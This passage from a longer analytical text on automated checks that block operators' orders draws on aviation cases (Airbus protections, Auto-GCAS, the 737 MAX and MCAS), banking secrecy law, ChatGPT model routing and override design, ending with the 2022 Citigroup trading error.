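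In Warsaw, the designers had chosen the wrong condition. On the Bilbao flight, a single cause led to wrong readings from two of the sources that were meant to check each other. On the Qantas flight, two of the three sources were right throughout, but the filter let through wrong data from the third. These failures show up differently in service and need different corrections.

When a check's condition is wrong, it blocks correct orders in the same circumstances every time, and maintenance staff will find no faulty parts. An airline could look for this by recording the time between the first wheel's contact and the spoilers' deployment, and seeing whether the delay grows with landing speed or rain. A designer can also compare the logic with the operating manual. Leyman calculated that the A320's logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed an extra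 20 knots in windshear, which left a margin of three knots in gusty winds. Airbus's limit of 15 knots would have left eight.

Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa temporarily recommended using less flap in extreme weather, which would reduce the lift that kept weight off the wheels. He had also heard that Airbus added logic that removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown but leaves enough for the pilots to abandon the landing and climb away. If the report about Airbus is accurate, the new logic replaced an all-or-nothing check with a graduated one. A partial response is safer when evidence of landing is incomplete, because the pilots can still recover if the aircraft has only bounced.

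A shared fault is harder to notice because the faulty sensors agree, and the computer may report the healthy sensor as defective. A better sign is a reading that stays constant while the aircraft climbs, turns or changes speed. On the Bilbao flight, the captain could see the protection's band on his airspeed display changing several minutes after the sensors froze. An inspection on the ground may find nothing, because the ice has melted.

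Airbus and the European regulator, EASA, first alerted pilots to the problem and told them how to work around it, as *German Investigators Cast Wider Net For Frozen AOA Sensors In Pamplona Dive* (2015) reports. Airbus later developed software that better detected blocked sensors. A fourth vane of the same design would add little protection if the same water could freeze it. Estimating the angle from the aircraft's speed, weight and load would be a better check, because it does not depend on a vane. By contrast, the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single fault was enough to trigger it wrongly.

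An untested pattern may first appear as brief, confusing faults that disappear when someone restarts the equipment. In September 2006, the same air data unit on the same Qantas aircraft had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. The crew switched it off, and engineers who realigned and tested it found no further problem. The ATSB considered it reasonable that nobody had investigated further, because such faults are common and the aircraft had two other units. Designers who wait for a harmful outcome will miss this kind of warning, though investigating every transient fault would take an airline too much time.

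Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off an air data unit that showed this type of fault. In December 2008, another Qantas A330 developed the same fault. Its crew switched off the unit after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory from the software and added a test that rejects a source if its readings keep jumping. It also examined how its computers would respond to spikes of different sizes, lengths and frequencies in other measurements, and found several less serious weaknesses.

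The ATSB never established what triggered the false data. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere may have struck a chip, but investigators could neither confirm nor rule this out. Airbus raised a similar concern in November 2025, after an A320-family aircraft pitched down without a command. It warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls on some aircraft in that family, and EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers. Comparing sensors cannot prevent this kind of error if it arises inside the computer that receives their readings.

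### What the protections have prevented

Investigations of failures can make these protections look worse than they are, because a successful activation often ends in a normal landing that attracts little attention. One that was investigated involved an Air France A321 approaching Paris in July 2012. Its crew did not notice that the speed was falling, and the stall protection activated. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records no damage. The pilots might have noticed the low speed in time anyway, so the case doesn't prove that the protection prevented a crash.

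The protection also helped in January 2009, when a US Airways A320 lost both engines after hitting birds and landed on the Hudson River in New York. The NTSB found that the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, so he could concentrate on the landing instead of judging how close he was to stalling. The protection also kept the aircraft from reaching the largest angle of attack that the normal rules would allow, which may have been a slight drawback.

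A June 2009 accident provides less direct evidence, because the protection was off. The speed sensors on an Air France A330 over the Atlantic gave inconsistent readings, probably because of ice, and the computers switched to alternate law, a mode without stall protection. The pilots then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and everyone on board died. Stall protection might have prevented the stall, but the bad data that forced the pilots to fly by hand had also disabled it. Even when a check is designed to shut off because its data are unreliable, and does so correctly, operators still need the skill to work without it.

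Airbus told the ATSB that modern aircraft with more complex systems have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. Envelope protection may have contributed, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect, because newer aircraft also have different engines, navigation equipment and ground-proximity warnings, and their crews train differently. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since it sells aircraft with this protection. The ATSB found no clear evidence that such flight-control systems had performed below an appropriate level of safety, but noted that nobody had systematically evaluated how often software design problems contribute to flight-control incidents.

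Critics also argue that a pilot may sometimes need to exceed the limits. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a near-vertical dive by pulling an estimated 5.5 times the force of gravity, more than twice the design limit. The manoeuvre damaged the tail, but the aircraft landed. Envelope protection would have prevented such a hard pull. Airbus replied that its protection would have kept the aircraft from entering the dive. Both claims could be true, and a designer would need to know how often pilots lose control despite the protection and then need to exceed its limits to recover.

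The known harm is small compared with that of a fatal stall. On the A330 and A340, repeated data spikes from one source caused one accident in 28 million flight hours, with serious injuries but no deaths. If the protection prevented even one fatal crash over the same period, it probably did more good than this failure did harm. This comparison leaves out frozen sensors and other causes of false activation.

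Airlines could improve the estimate with data they already have. Flight recorders register the angle of attack and the pilot's stick movements, so an airline could find every activation of the protection and check it against the aircraft's speed, weight and load to judge whether it was correct. The count would then include false activations that crews never reported and correct ones that ended in an ordinary landing.

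## Deciding what the operator can see

Once designers have decided what a check tests and how firmly it blocks, they have to decide how much of this to show the operator. They can show or hide four things separately, although people often argue about a check's visibility as if it were a single choice.

| What the designer can show | In the lane-change example |
|---|---|
| That the check exists, and what it tests | The handbook explains that the car may hold the steering if another vehicle is close behind in the next lane |
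| Whether it is working now | A dashboard light comes on when dirt covers the sensor |
| That it has just blocked an order | A tone sounds when the driver turns the wheel and the car stays in its lane |
| Why it blocked the order | The display shows where the other car is |

Many disputes about invisible checks confuse telling people that a check exists, telling them its limits, and telling them when it acts. Someone who thinks alarms distract drivers has a reason to leave out the warning tone, but not to leave the check out of the handbook. Someone who fears that criminals will learn a bank's limits has a reason to hide the limits, but the bank can still tell a customer that it has stopped a payment.

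### Fewer needless alerts

As Inagaki and Sheridan point out, a driver who stays in lane may never notice a block that the car has prepared by mistake. But if the car also sounds an alert each time it prepares a block, the needless warnings return. When a faster car is coming up and the driver has no wish to change lanes, the probability of one is

P(needless alert) = P(intention wrongly detected) × P(danger recognised).

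Suppose this situation occurs 1,000 times, and the computer always recognises the faster car but wrongly detects an intention to change lanes 2% of the time. The driver would hear 20 alerts while doing nothing wrong.

The car can avoid these alerts without hiding its blocks if it sounds the tone only when the driver turns the wheel and meets resistance. A driver who stays in lane then hears nothing, and one who tries to move over learns at once that the car is holding the wheel. But an earlier alert might have persuaded that driver not to turn at all. The argument for silence is therefore strong while a check is only preparing to block, and much weaker once it has blocked an order.

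### The ground-collision system on US fighters

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed over forty years to such accidents.

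Engineers first tried warnings, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the six different warning systems they added to the F-16 did not change its accident rate. A warning has to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so it often sounded when the pilot still had the aircraft under control. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings or switched them off, and no warning can help an unconscious pilot.

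The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with the highest ground ahead on a digital map. If the path touches the ground, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot. During the recovery it can cancel the pilot's stick movements, so it blocks the order of a disoriented pilot who is flying towards the ground. It also acts for a pilot who has lost consciousness.

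The designers required, in order of priority, that the system not cause an accident, not keep pilots from carrying out their mission, and prevent collisions. If preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system stays inactive.

To meet the second requirement, the engineers had to learn when pilots would consider a recovery premature. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe the flight tests in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. Pilots flew towards the ground in different conditions, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. From this the engineers calculated a "nuisance budget", the time between when a recovery stops seeming premature and the last moment when the hardest recovery would still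 clear the ground. For example, if pilots objected to any recovery more than 5 seconds before impact and the aircraft needed 3.5 seconds, the system would have 1.5 seconds in which to act.

In normal flying, the pilot notices almost nothing of the system. But pilots know it is there and can turn it off, and two arrows on the display in front of them move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. When it does act, it pulls the aircraft up at five times the force of gravity, which pilots notice without a warning tone.

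Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, who said that the low rate of false alarms mattered most to their trust and that the arrows helped them anticipate the system. These are the opinions of a few unusually expert pilots, and the interviews include no comparison with pilots who flew without the arrows. The researchers also warn that pilots could use the arrows, which show how much room is left, to fly closer to the ground.

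*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That record supports waiting until the last moment to intervene, but not hiding a block from the operator afterward.

### Hiding limits from dishonest operators

A fraudster or rogue trader who learns a check's limits can stay just inside them. Keeping the limits secret gives less protection than it may seem to, because even an unexplained result reveals something about them. Suppose a bank stops payments above a secret amount that could be any of 128 values. A customer who always tries the middle of the remaining range can find it in seven attempts, since each result rules out half the values.

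Hiding the reason works better when a check combines many kinds of evidence, because a refusal then does not reveal which of them caused it. A bank can also limit the number of attempts, or treat a series of payments just below the limit as suspicious. Some limits do not need to be secret. It is public knowledge that banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but the law makes it an offence to split a deposit to avoid the report.

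### Automation surprise

The main argument against blocking orders silently comes from research on airline cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) follows Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) in defining automation surprises as situations in which crews are "surprised by actions taken (or not taken) by the autoflight system". A blocked order is usually an action not taken, which is harder to notice because there is nothing to see.

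When a pilot presses the wrong button or the system changes its own mode, the crew's understanding no longer matches what the system is set to do. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally don't notice this mismatch from their displays, but only when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend. By then there may be too little time to recover.

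Woods and Sarter list the questions that crews ask about such incidents, including "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?" and "How do I stop this machine from doing this?" A clear announcement of a block would answer the first question, and a reason would answer the second. Answering the third requires an override that the operator knows about.

They also say that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the operator has an incomplete idea of how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A designer creates the last two conditions by leaving a check out of the manual and letting it block orders silently. If the check can also act by itself, as Airbus stall protection can, all three are present.

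Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, incidents, simulator studies and conversations, and paraphrased much of what people told them. Their work gives a good picture of how surprises happen but not of how common they are. In 2017, Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts published a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three automation surprises a year on average. Fewer than 10% of the cases the researchers reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience and during duty periods of more than eight hours. The survey relied on memory, so it could have missed surprises the pilots had forgotten or never noticed.

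Researchers disagree about what causes automation surprises. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts an explanation based on the individual operator's thinking with one based on how people and machines make sense of a situation together. De Boer and Hurts concluded that surprises come from the complexity of the system and its displays rather than from errors of thought. The subtitle of *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) attributes the problem to inappropriate feedback rather than too much automation. More training should help if the fault lies mainly in the operator's understanding, but if it lies mainly in the feedback, a trained operator will still be surprised by a block that looks exactly like a broken control.

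Feedback helps only as far as the operator can take it in. According to Woods and Sarter, the demands on an operator's attention rise as a situation becomes more unusual or dangerous, and a system that is hard to use adds work just when those demands are highest. A driver who is swerving can take in a tone and perhaps an arrow, but not a sentence, so the full explanation can wait until the car has stopped.

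### What operators do after an unexplained refusal

An operator who gives an order and sees no result may assume the machine did not register it and give the order again. If the check has refused the order, repeating it only wastes time, but if the check has delayed it, all the orders may take effect later. A customer who enters a £2,000 payment three times because the bank's website does not mention a delay could end up paying £6,000.

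If a soft block acts on a physical control without an announcement, the operator may push harder. A driver who thinks the steering is stiff, for example, can override the block without knowing that the car has detected a danger. The designer meant the extra force to show that the driver had considered the warning and disagreed, but if the driver received no warning, it shows only that they wanted to turn.

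The operator may also diagnose the wrong fault. At Warsaw, the A320's pilot asked his colleague for help with the wheel brakes, which had no fault. The software was blocking them. A crew in this position might spend its time on a hydraulic checklist. An operator who does not know that a check exists cannot consider it as an explanation, even with more evidence.

Preventing each of these mistakes takes different information. Announcing the block is enough to prevent repeated orders. To stop operators from pushing harder without thinking, the announcement must also make clear that the order was blocked because it failed a check. To let them decide whether the block is right, it must explain why the order failed.

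### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX pilots received almost none of this information. Boeing began developing the aircraft in 2011 as a more fuel-efficient version of the 737, in response to competition from Airbus. Because of its larger engines, the nose tended to rise too easily at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counter this.

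MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots adjust, or trim, the same surface with thumb switches on the control column. The software activated when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

If that sensor read too high, MCAS could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it and bring the nose back up by pressing the trim switches. But about five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the reading was still high, so it repeatedly undid the pilots' trim inputs after they had taken effect. It was not a check on a single order, because it did not test whether a particular trim input was safe or block it.

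#### How MCAS came to be left out of the manual

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the omission to the start of the programme. In 2013, Boeing tried to avoid having MCAS defined as a new function, because that would have raised costs and made certification and pilot training more demanding. On 30 March 2016, the programme's senior leaders approved a redesign of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

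The redesign made the omission more serious, because it let MCAS operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser much further. The committee found that even the chief project engineer, who approved the design, did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing engineers had raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016, but their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly and sometimes dismissed them.

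Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond in time. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that MCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and described the result as "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing never told the FAA, its customers or their pilots about this.

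Staff working for the committee's Democratic majority wrote this account. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The staff mostly treated this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate, rather than disputing it.

#### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his trim switches and kept the aircraft flying. He then gave control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

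A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before, with a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. The crew did not know about MCAS, but they stopped it by switching off the electric trim, and they reached their destination. What they had learned did not reach the next crew. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the aircraft's log did not record the continuous stall warning or the checklist the earlier crew had used.

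After this crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to a false activation, and Boeing described MCAS in a message to them. The same failure still contributed to the loss of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, with 157 people on board. The crew switched off the electric trim but could not move the stabiliser by hand because the aircraft was flying too fast. When they switched the trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* counts four false activations and describes how they became difficult and finally impossible to oppose.

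#### What investigators concluded

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), including MCAS's reliance on one sensor. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, their chairman said that the design and certification of MCAS were inadequate and that neither the flight manual nor the training had covered it. The investigators also found that Boeing had misjudged how crews would respond, especially to repeated activations.

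The NTSB agreed that MCAS contributed to the Ethiopian crash, but argued that the Ethiopian investigators should also have acknowledged that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures available at the time. According to Good Morning America, the NTSB had found that both crews faced many alarms at once, which probably added to their confusion.

Information was missing from the cockpit as well as the manual. Boeing had rejected a light to show that MCAS was operating. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional display. The pilots could see the trim wheels turning beside their seats when MCAS acted, but these wheels also turn during normal flight, and nothing indicated why they were turning.

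No one can know whether describing MCAS in the manual would have saved the Lion Air flight. The Ethiopian crash suggests that knowing a system exists is not enough when its actions are hard to recognise and stop. Better displays would not have corrected a design that let MCAS overcome the pilots because of one faulty sensor. Before the aircraft returned to service in the United States in late 2020, the FAA required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. It also required that pilots be able to overcome MCAS by pulling on the control column alone.

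### When the law requires secrecy

The Boeing pilots would have been safer with more information, and nobody would have gained by deceiving them. But a bank that stops a payment may have a reason not to explain why, because it may be dealing with a criminal who would use the explanation to hide money or destroy evidence.

Under the United Kingdom's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can report this to the National Crime Agency and ask for consent to make the payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does not reply in that time, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 more.

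Bank staff who tell the customer about the report commit an offence if this is likely to prejudice an investigation, and can go to prison for up to two years. The rule still allows some communication. A customer can read the Act and will notice that the money has not arrived, but the bank may have to hide the reason, including the existence of a report.

This can conflict with the 2024 rule on suspected fraud, under which a bank must tell the customer why it is holding a payment unless that would be unlawful. An explanation may help a deceived customer recognise the fraud, but it can also help a customer who is laundering money. The bank therefore has to decide which kind of customer it has before it explains anything.

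A bank may suspect a customer wrongly, because the legal threshold for suspicion is low. English courts have held that suspicion requires a more than fanciful possibility, which is far below a probability of one half. Many of the customers from whom a bank must withhold the reason for a block could therefore be innocent, and without knowing the reason they cannot correct a mistake, such as confusion with someone of the same name.

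Others have to look for such mistakes instead. The National Crime Agency can give consent. If it asks for more time after the first 31 days, a judge decides, and may exclude the customer and their lawyers from part of the hearing. The Financial Ombudsman Service can examine a complaint about the bank and accept some of the evidence in confidence.

A customer can also sue, but a lawsuit may take a long time. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC's private bank delayed four payments for a customer named Jayesh Shah, who said the delays cost him more than $300 million. He asked the courts to make the bank prove that it had really been suspicious. The bank won in 2012, more than five years after the first delay. The judge accepted that its staff had genuinely been suspicious, and that the bank had been entitled to withhold information from Shah while the law required it.

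Where the law forbids giving the customer a reason, the reviewer has to see the evidence and be able to lift the block while the order is still useful. A review years later can only compensate the customer. The 31-day limit helps, because after it someone has to justify the delay to a judge, but 31 days may be too long for an urgent payment such as a house deposit.

### Requests that go to a different AI model

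Some AI services redirect a request instead of refusing it. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where its software detected signs of acute distress, to a slower model designed to reason before it answers. This would happen whichever model the user had selected.

Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that the company had begun testing the arrangement. He said that the software selected a model separately for each message, that the change was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

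The user's order in this case includes a question and a choice of model, and ChatGPT answers the question with a different model. This may be the right response to someone in danger, who could get a more careful answer without a message that seems to accuse or diagnose them. But a user who chose the original model for its style or for a comparison could mistake the new model's answer for the original's.

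OpenAI disclosed that the check existed and described its general purpose. It promised to identify the model on request rather than announce each switch. A user therefore has to suspect a change before asking about it, and will probably suspect one only when an answer seems odd. The pilots Woods and Sarter described discovered in the same way that their automation was in the wrong mode.

Asking which model is active may also give a misleading answer. If the software chooses a model for each message, a neutral question like this could go back to the user's chosen model, even though a different one answered the previous message. Labelling each answer with the model that produced it would avoid this. The label need not include the reason for the switch, so a distressed user could learn which model had replied without reading a judgement about their state of mind.

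### When silence seems to mean that all is well

So far this section has covered what the operator should see when a check blocks an order. Most of the time the check blocks nothing, and operators draw conclusions from that too.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a weak and a strong form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In the weak form, people follow a system's signal, or its silence, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they are aware of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper's example of relying on silence is a pilot who does not correct a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, although the altimeter reading does not match the flight plan.

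Lyell and colleagues saw similar behavior in medical students when the check was present but silent. Experience does not necessarily prevent such omissions. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to them than inexperienced ones.

It is sometimes reasonable for an operator to trust an order more because the check did not block it. In the earlier hospital example, one order in 10,000 was dangerous, and the check caught 99% of the dangerous orders. If that check is working and does not block an order, the probability that the order is dangerous falls to about one in a million, so a doctor can sensibly give it less scrutiny.

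The evidence is much weaker if the check might be off. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it has stopped working without anyone noticing. A dangerous order then passes in silence with probability

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595,

instead of 0.01, and the risk after silence is about six in a million. If the doctor could see that the check was off, the risk would be one in 10,000 and the order would deserve a closer look. Showing whether a check is working therefore changes what its silence means. The silence also means nothing about matters that the check does not test. Software that compares doses with a limit provides no evidence that the doctor has opened the right patient's record.

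Jovchevski and colleagues count reliance as bias only if the operator could have recognised contradictory evidence with reasonable effort. They regard the weak form of this bias as a kind of negligence in high-stakes work. By this definition, an operator who trusts a check that has failed invisibly, and who has no other sign of danger, is not biased, and the criticism belongs to whoever hid the failure.

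A light that shows the check is working may not be enough. According to the FAA standard, users cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and people stop noticing a light that has been green for months. The display should make a change more prominent than a steady state. Auto-GCAS, for example, is meant to turn itself off if it cannot verify its sensors, as FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains. This prevents it from flying an aircraft into the ground on false data, but a pilot who has not noticed the change may still expect it to step in.

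Giving reasons can create a different kind of reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and others in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. Participants still trusted the aid more when they were told why it might make mistakes. A reason for a block could likewise persuade operators to abandon good orders. The reason should therefore be evidence they can examine, such as "allergy to penicillin recorded in 2019", which a doctor can ask the patient about, rather than a general assurance that the order is unsafe.

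### An arrangement that can be tested

The evidence supports a starting point in which the designer documents that the check exists and what it cannot detect, lets the operator see whether it is working, and has the system announce every block and give a reason. Anyone who wants to hide any of this information has to specify what, from whom and for how long. The designer can test each part with people who will use the system.

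| What the designer shows | Usual arrangement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and limits | In the manual and the training | After training, operators state which orders the check can block and which dangers it will miss |
| Working state | Always available, with an alert when it changes | An instructor turns the check off during a simulated task and measures how long operators take to notice |
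| A block | An announcement when the operator meets it, not while the check is preparing | Operators distinguish blocked orders from broken controls in time to respond |
| The reason | Evidence that the operator can examine | Operators who see the reason abandon more dangerous orders and fewer good ones than operators who do not |

A small test cannot show that failures are rare. If 30 operators all recognise a block, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. If 300 operators all recognise it, the rate is probably below 1%. The test also has to include the noise and workload of real use, because a tone that everyone notices in a quiet room may go unheard among other alarms.

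The reason can be tested with two quantities from the cost rule for hard and soft blocks. A useful reason should raise b, the share of dangerous orders that operators abandon, and lower s, the share of good orders that they abandon. If it raises both, it has made operators more obedient without helping them tell dangerous orders from good ones.

Sometimes a designer can justify hiding the reason for a block from the operator, for example when a bank suspects a crime. An independent reviewer should then receive the reason, the order and the evidence, and have the power to lift the block. The reviewer must act before the order loses its value. To test this, the organisation could give reviewers a few past blocks that it knows were mistaken, without identifying them, and measure how many they lift and how long they take. The operator can still learn that the order was blocked and where to ask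 for a review, unless the law forbids that too.

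## Designing the override

An operator who sees why a check has blocked an order may conclude that the check is wrong. The designer has to decide what the operator can do then. An override has to be easy enough for operators to correct a false block in time, but not so easy that they use it on orders the check should stop.

### Who should have the last word

Many engineers hold that a person must have final authority over automation. Their argument has three premises:

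1. The operator is responsible for the safety of the system.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they have no authority to control.
3. Only a person can deal with a situation that the designers did not foresee.

They conclude that the operator must be able to override any machine.

Inagaki and Sheridan cite Charles Billings and David Woods on the link between responsibility and command. Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argues that because people are responsible for the outcome, they must be in command, and that they can command only if they are involved in the work and informed about it. Woods emphasizes the double bind of an operator who must answer for the result but cannot in practice overrule the machine. Others may blame the operator either for obeying the machine when it was wrong or for resisting it when it was right.

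Inagaki and Sheridan reply that the conclusion holds only in some situations. An operator may fail to notice a danger, misunderstand it, or misjudge what will happen next. Even an operator who understands the situation may have too little time to act. In such cases they would let the machine temporarily take authority without asking. They acknowledge that this breaks Billings's principles. It is also hard to reconcile with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

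Inagaki and Sheridan's reply is strongest against the first two premises. A driver who cannot see the car in the blind spot has the authority to change lanes but not the information to use it well, so leaving the decision to the driver does not make it fair to hold them responsible for a collision. The reply is weaker against the third premise, because it shows that people sometimes fail where a machine would succeed, but not that a machine can handle situations its designers never imagined. Inagaki and Sheridan partly concede this when they suggest letting drivers take back authority by pushing harder on the wheel.

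The argument for giving the operator an override also proves less than its supporters want. People make the rules about who is responsible, and an employer or manufacturer can accept responsibility for the orders its machine refuses. Even if only a person can handle the unforeseen, that person need not be the one who gave the order. When a trader needs a risk manager to raise a limit, for example, a human still makes the final decision. This works only if the other person can respond in time. In a car or a cockpit nobody else can, so the designer has to choose between an override for the operator and none at all.

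### Airbus and Boeing

The two largest makers of airliners, Airbus and Boeing, differ on whether pilots can override a limit on banking. In normal conditions, an Airbus A320 will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. A Boeing 777 starts to push back against the pilot's controls at about 35 degrees, but a pilot who applies more force can bank further.

Airbus decides in advance which manoeuvres are never worth the risk, so a pilot in an emergency can move the stick fully and at once without having to judge where the limit is, as the captain did over the Hudson. Boeing leaves that decision to the pilot in flight, who can accept damage to the aircraft to avoid something worse.

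The Airbus policy does the most harm when the computer has false data. The crew near Bilbao could stop the protection only by disabling it, so it no longer applied to any of their later orders. If the limit had yielded to extra force on the controls, they might have overridden the one wrong command and kept the protection afterward.

However, extra force is a poor test of judgement. A frightened pilot who pulls hard by reflex sends the same signal as one who has considered the limit and decided to exceed it. A policy of letting pilots override the automation also has to hold for each function on the aircraft. Boeing's own MCAS, for example, could overpower the pilots.

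### Six kinds of override

Most designs fall into six kinds. The times in the table are rough estimates, and they assume an operator who knows the procedure.

| Override | Time needed | How easily it becomes a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | About a second | Very easily, because the same click dismisses every warning |
| Extra force | Under a second | Slowly if blocks are rare, but alarm can produce the same push |
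| Stated reason | 5 to 30 seconds | Easily, if the operator can choose the first item on a list or type a full stop |
| Second person's approval | Seconds if the person is present, otherwise minutes or hours | Fairly easily, if the colleague always agrees |
| Emergency access with a later review | Seconds | Easily, if nobody carries out the review |
| Switching the check off | Seconds, and no time at all for later orders | Most easily, because one action saves all later effort |

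A habit forms when the same response is nearly always right. In the earlier hospital example, only 1.9% of the single check's blocks were correct, so a doctor who confirmed every order without reading would be right about 98% of the time. Making the check more accurate may weaken this habit, but changing the button will not do much.

Requiring operators to give a reason for an override slows them down and gives the designer something to study. If 50 doctors write that a patient has taken the same two drugs safely for years, the check probably needs an exception for such patients. But the effort of giving a reason can also discourage good orders, as it apparently did in the Philadelphia trial of a warfarin block.

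A second person also needs evidence independent of the operator. A colleague who is only told "the system is being difficult again, can you approve this?" learns what the operator believes but nothing about the order itself.

Emergency access suits work in which an operator may have only seconds to act and nobody to ask. For example, a hospital can let any doctor open a restricted record by declaring an emergency, then ask the doctor to justify it the next day. The prospect of review deters misuse without blocking the doctor. This works only if emergency access is rare enough to review, since a reviewer can carefully examine a dozen uses a month but not several hundred a day.

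Switching off a failed check is sometimes the only remedy, but it is also the most dangerous option because it leaves later orders unchecked. When fighter pilots turned off their ground warnings, they stopped getting the true warnings as well as the false ones.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022: an override that was too easy

The fullest account of this case is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave. On a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell US$58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such a basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system.

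The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth US$7,684.40, so the system created 349 share orders in 13 countries with a total value of US$444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value of the basket. The data feed that supplied the index price was down, so the system multiplied the number of units the trader had entered by −1 instead of by the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which seemed to confirm the 58 million the trader was expecting, and the trader went on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

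At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, lists 65 of them as hard blocks, which applied to single share orders above US$2 billion or 200 million shares. The rest were soft blocks. One of these, at the bottom of the list, concerned the total value of the basket, which had a soft limit of US$100 million. Instead of the total, it displayed a message that the system could not find the figure because market data were missing.

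The pop-up had one button to cancel everything and one to override the soft warnings. The trader clicked the override without scrolling down. Reading the whole list would have taken about twelve minutes at one second a line. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that the design may have trained traders to click through warnings.

A final confirmation box then showed 291 orders worth about US$196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, and the trader clicked OK. The message was short, correct and fully visible, but it didn't stop the error. By then the trader had checked the value once and dismissed a long list, so the box probably looked like a formality.

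| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | US$444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | US$248 billion |
| Passed to the trading system | 291 | US$196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | US$7 billion |
| Accepted for sale over the day | 284 | US$189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | US$163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | US$1.4 billion |

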